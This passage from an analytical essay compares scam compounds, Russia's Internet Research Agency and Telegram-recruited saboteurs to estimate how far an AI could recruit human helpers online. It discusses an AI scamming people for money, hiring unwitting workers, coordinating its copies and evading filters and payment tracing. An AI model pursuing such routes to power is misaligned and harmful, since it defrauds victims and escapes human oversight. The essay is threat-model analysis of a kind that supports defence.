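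Many of the bosses moved to hotels and apartments in Vietnam, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, and as far away as Nigeria, according to Le (2026) in *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*. A Vietnamese investigator told Le that a 15-person operation there would cost less than $4,000 to start.

### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 US presidential election. It was far smaller than the scam compounds. Dozens of employees ran the American accounts, according to Engadget's (2019) coverage of special counsel Robert Mueller's report. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* puts the agency's operating costs at about $1.25 million a month. Its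 staff produced over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets.

Facebook estimated that 126 million people could have seen the agency's content over two years. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that at least 32 million Americans could have seen it on Twitter in the eight months before the election. They collected the posts in 1,496 users' feeds and surveyed those users before and during the campaign.

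One per cent of users accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed had four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already leaned towards Donald Trump, the candidate it supported.

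Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's political views, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. Their central estimate was that exposure moved votes 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

This is good evidence against a large effect on Twitter users, but the study could easily have missed a small one. An effect the size of Facebook's 2012 reminder to vote, 0.24 percentage points, would fall well within the interval, yet among 32 million people it would amount to about 77,000 votes. The heavily exposed 1% of the sample was only about 15 people. Eady and colleagues warn that their data are observational and don't cover other platforms or hacked documents. They add that a foreign campaign can have an effect through the domestic reaction to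 it.

The agency's attempts to organise real events are more relevant to compliance. Mueller's team identified "dozens" of American rallies that the agency had set up through social media, according to The Hill's *Mueller identified ‘dozens’ of US rallies organized by Russian troll farm*. Turnout ranged from nobody to hundreds of people. The Senate committee found that the agency also persuaded some Americans to sign petitions, share personal information and teach self-defence courses.

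Suppose 50 rallies drew an average of 100 people each (both numbers are invented). That would be 5,000 participants, or one for every 25,000 Facebook users who might have seen the agency's content. The share among people who saw an invitation would be higher. But the participants thought they were joining other Americans in a cause they presumably already supported, so the rallies don't show how many people would knowingly help a foreign government.

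### Saboteurs hired on Telegram

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the messaging app Telegram to recruit strangers for arson and other sabotage. Recruiters usually offer money, and recruits may never meet the person paying them or learn who that person works for.

By late 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had identified about 800 Ukrainians, including about 240 minors, whom Russia had recruited over roughly two years. If about 30 million people live in government-controlled Ukraine, that is around 27 recruits per million residents. In the invented building example, only two people helped per million approached, even though the task was much easier.

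The comparison could understate or overstate how often people would help an AI. Many of the 30 million never received an offer, and the SBU must have missed some recruits, so the rate among people approached was higher. But some of the 800 were caught before they did any damage, and Russia had to pay for help that an AI in the building example got for free.

Recruits elsewhere in Europe have also caused serious damage. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid for Ukraine. The young British man who organised the attack had been in contact over Telegram with Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, and was later jailed for 17 years. That May, a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius after recruiters promised him money and a car. Another fire the same month destroyed a Warsaw shopping centre with about 1,400 shops, and Poland blames Russian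 intelligence for it. None of these attacks gave Russia control over the places where they happened.

Ukrainian authorities have warned schoolchildren and parents about such offers and set up a Telegram chatbot for reporting them. A report may save a potential recruit from prison and prevent a fire, but a recruiter in Russia, like a scammer, can open another account.

### The case that these efforts are near an upper limit

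The scam gangs had good reason to find out what else strangers would do for them, and they had years of practice, tens of billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of workers. Russia had the resources of a state. Between them, they got money, a few crowds and some fires. A sceptic can reasonably ask why an AI that sends more messages of the same kind would get different results.

Scam losses are still rising, which suggests that scams are not yet near their limit. UNODC (2024), the UN's drugs and crime office, put losses in East and Southeast Asia at $18–37 billion in 2023. According to tabla!'s *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026), losses at least tripled by 2025, though the newer estimate also covers Australia and New Zealand, which may explain a little of the rise. Chainalysis reports slower growth, from more than $12 billion in each of the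 past five years to a likely record of $17 billion in 2025.

The scammers did gain some control. A walled town with armed guards and friendly police is a kind of local power, and some of these gangs have rebuilt their operations after repeated raids. Talking to strangers supplied the money, but the gangs gained this power by paying officials and imprisoning workers.

The Internet Research Agency's poor results are weak evidence of a limit on AI outreach because the agency was small. It cost $1.25 million a month, or $15 million a year, and the scam industry's estimated worldwide revenue could pay for more than 4,000 such agencies. Nobody has tried the same work with 4,000 times the staff. The results might have been just as poor, since most people saw far more news than propaganda.

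Scammers also had little reason to seek anything except money. Someone who trusts a scammer enough to send him $100,000 might also be willing to rent him an office or carry a parcel, but the money is worth more to the scammer. The compounds are therefore good evidence of how much money outreach can bring in, but very little evidence of how many of the same victims would have done other favours.

### The case that they are only a lower limit

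An AI has several advantages over a human workforce, and the most obvious is that it saves labour. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that the scale of fraud used to be limited because a trained person had to talk with each victim for weeks in the victim's language.

Chinese New Year provides some evidence that a shortage of workers limits pig-butchering scams more than a shortage of willing victims does. Burns Koven reports that since around 2022, the money flowing into these scams has dropped noticeably during the seven-day public holiday, after adjusting for trends and seasons. If willing victims were the main constraint, the holiday would matter less, since the same victims would still be there afterwards. However, the drop doesn't show which workers were missing. They could be the people who chat with victims, the senior staff who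 ask for the money or the launderers who move it.

An AI could replace the people who chat. At the earlier estimate of 12,000 conversations per server, about 500 servers could handle the six million conversations that the compounds might have going. If the per-server estimate is ten times too high, it would take about 5,000 servers. Either number is small compared with 300,000 workers who have to be housed, guarded and fed.

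But skilled labour seems less scarce than this argument assumes. Compounds train new workers quickly with scripts and playbooks. Le describes experienced managers posting CVs on Telegram that list their languages, the markets they have targeted and the size of their teams. The scarcest workers are probably the senior staff who handle the final stage, and an AI would end that shortage only if it could do their job too.

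Scam gangs once needed speakers of each victim's language, which may be one reason they trafficked people from so many countries. Gressel and colleagues found that workers now use ChatGPT to write fluently in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French. Recent takings therefore already include much of the benefit of AI translation, so a fully automated scammer would gain less from it than a comparison with 2020 would suggest.

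The same is partly true of scripted talk. A Malaysian trafficking victim described copying and pasting prepared dialogue, which must often have sounded stilted. An AI can respond to what a person has just said, and in the app experiment people trusted the AI more than they trusted the humans. But workers now paste victims' messages into ChatGPT and ask for replies, so a victim may already be talking to an AI through a worker. The need for a worker still limits the number of chats.

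Few victims seem to notice when scammers use AI. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. Scammers use ChatGPT so routinely that these shares would probably be higher if most victims could tell.

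In a more direct comparison, Burns Koven testified that scams linked by cryptocurrency payments to sellers of AI tools took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. This 4.5-fold gap probably overstates AI's contribution, because large, well-organised gangs are more likely to buy such tools. Burns Koven also stated that scams using phishing kits are 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, a difference that is hard to attribute to the kits alone.

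The AI-linked scams received about nine times as many payments a day (35.1 on average, compared with 3.89), and their median daily revenue was also about nine times as high. This suggests they got more payments rather than larger ones, although the comparison mixes averages with medians. Burns Koven thinks AI is also making the larger scams more persuasive, but the figures fit an increase in the number of victims at least as well.

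An AI might differ most from human gangs in how well it coordinates. The compounds contain many separate companies that compete for victims and workers. Copies of one AI could share everything they learned and work towards one goal. If one copy found a better way to answer an objection, the others could use it within minutes.

Human scammers already coordinate with each other. Managers distribute successful AI prompts to their staff, and online markets sell scripts, stolen data and money laundering. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a UN report on how groups share these services and reinvest their profits. An AI would therefore be improving on an organised industry, and its larger advantage would be that its copies wouldn't need to be paid, watched or locked in.

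The evidence is thinnest on aims other than money, which would matter most to the recruitment argument. The scam compounds asked for little except money, but the Russian campaigns had other aims, and their rallies and sabotage show that strangers approached online will sometimes turn up somewhere or commit a crime. An AI could approach many more people, in any language, but it would still need money to offer them or a cause they already believed in.

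The human record looks like a lower limit on how much money AI scams could take, because human scammers' takings are still growing and labour seems to limit them. The record is poor evidence either way about political persuasion. The main obstacle to getting people to help with something illegal is probably that so few are willing, and cheaper conversation helps only by reaching more of them.

### Could scam money buy the help?

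An AI that couldn't talk people into helping might earn money from some people and use it to pay others. The people who paid it wouldn't also have to be willing to do it favours, so the compliance rates for payments and favours could differ. For example, the AI could get money from millions of strangers who would never rent it an office, then pay an estate agent the normal price for one.

The sums are large compared with what hiring help costs. The $3.2 million that an average AI-linked scam takes in would have funded the Internet Research Agency for about two and a half months. Scam gangs already use their income to pay guards, programmers, smugglers and officials. Le describes an advert offering $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a job that appeared to involve video calls with romance-scam victims. People can do much ordinary work without knowing who their employer really is.

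So the difficulty of persuading people limits the help an AI could get less than the rates for unpaid favours suggest. Even a scam with a very low conversion rate could raise enough money to hire several full-time workers, who wouldn't have to be lonely, devoted or deluded. The AI might also steal money without persuading anybody, or earn it honestly, and then it wouldn't need the million conversations.

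Money is also limited as a way to gain power. Cryptocurrency leaves a public record, and some of it can be frozen, so a scammer has to launder it before spending much. Paid helpers may leave or talk when the payments stop or when they realise what they are working for. Some people in the posts an AI might need would refuse any bribe, and anyone it asks could report the offer. The gangs have had billions of dollars for years and have mostly bought local protection with it. That is partly because they wanted nothing more, but it is also a reason not to assume that money easily buys power.

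### Defenders have AI too

An AI that recruits people in 2027 will also face better defences than the gangs did in 2016 or 2022. Burns Koven argues that AI can spot a likely scam when someone is about to send money. Each case also improves tracing, because one victim's payment can lead investigators to hundreds of others and sometimes to the compound. Chainalysis sells such tools and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

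Warning scam victims has had modest results so far. HSToday reports that the FBI's Operation Level Up, which finds and warns people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam, has notified over 8,000 victims since 2024 and reduced losses by more than $500 million, or about $60,000 per person. But even if all the savings had come in 2025, they would equal less than 5% of the cryptocurrency losses reported that year. AI could help the programme find many more victims, though somebody would still have to convince them that they were being scammed.

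Reading conversations works less well. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting chats through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of them. Most of the messages were friendly and harmless by themselves. A filter that analyzed weeks of conversation together might do better, but it would also have to avoid flagging real couples who met online.

Defences based on payments would therefore help most against scams, including those an AI might run to raise money. They would not stop people from doing an AI unpaid favours. An AI also has no building full of workers for police to raid, but it would still need accounts, computing power and somewhere to keep its money, and the companies that provide these can use their own AI to look for it.
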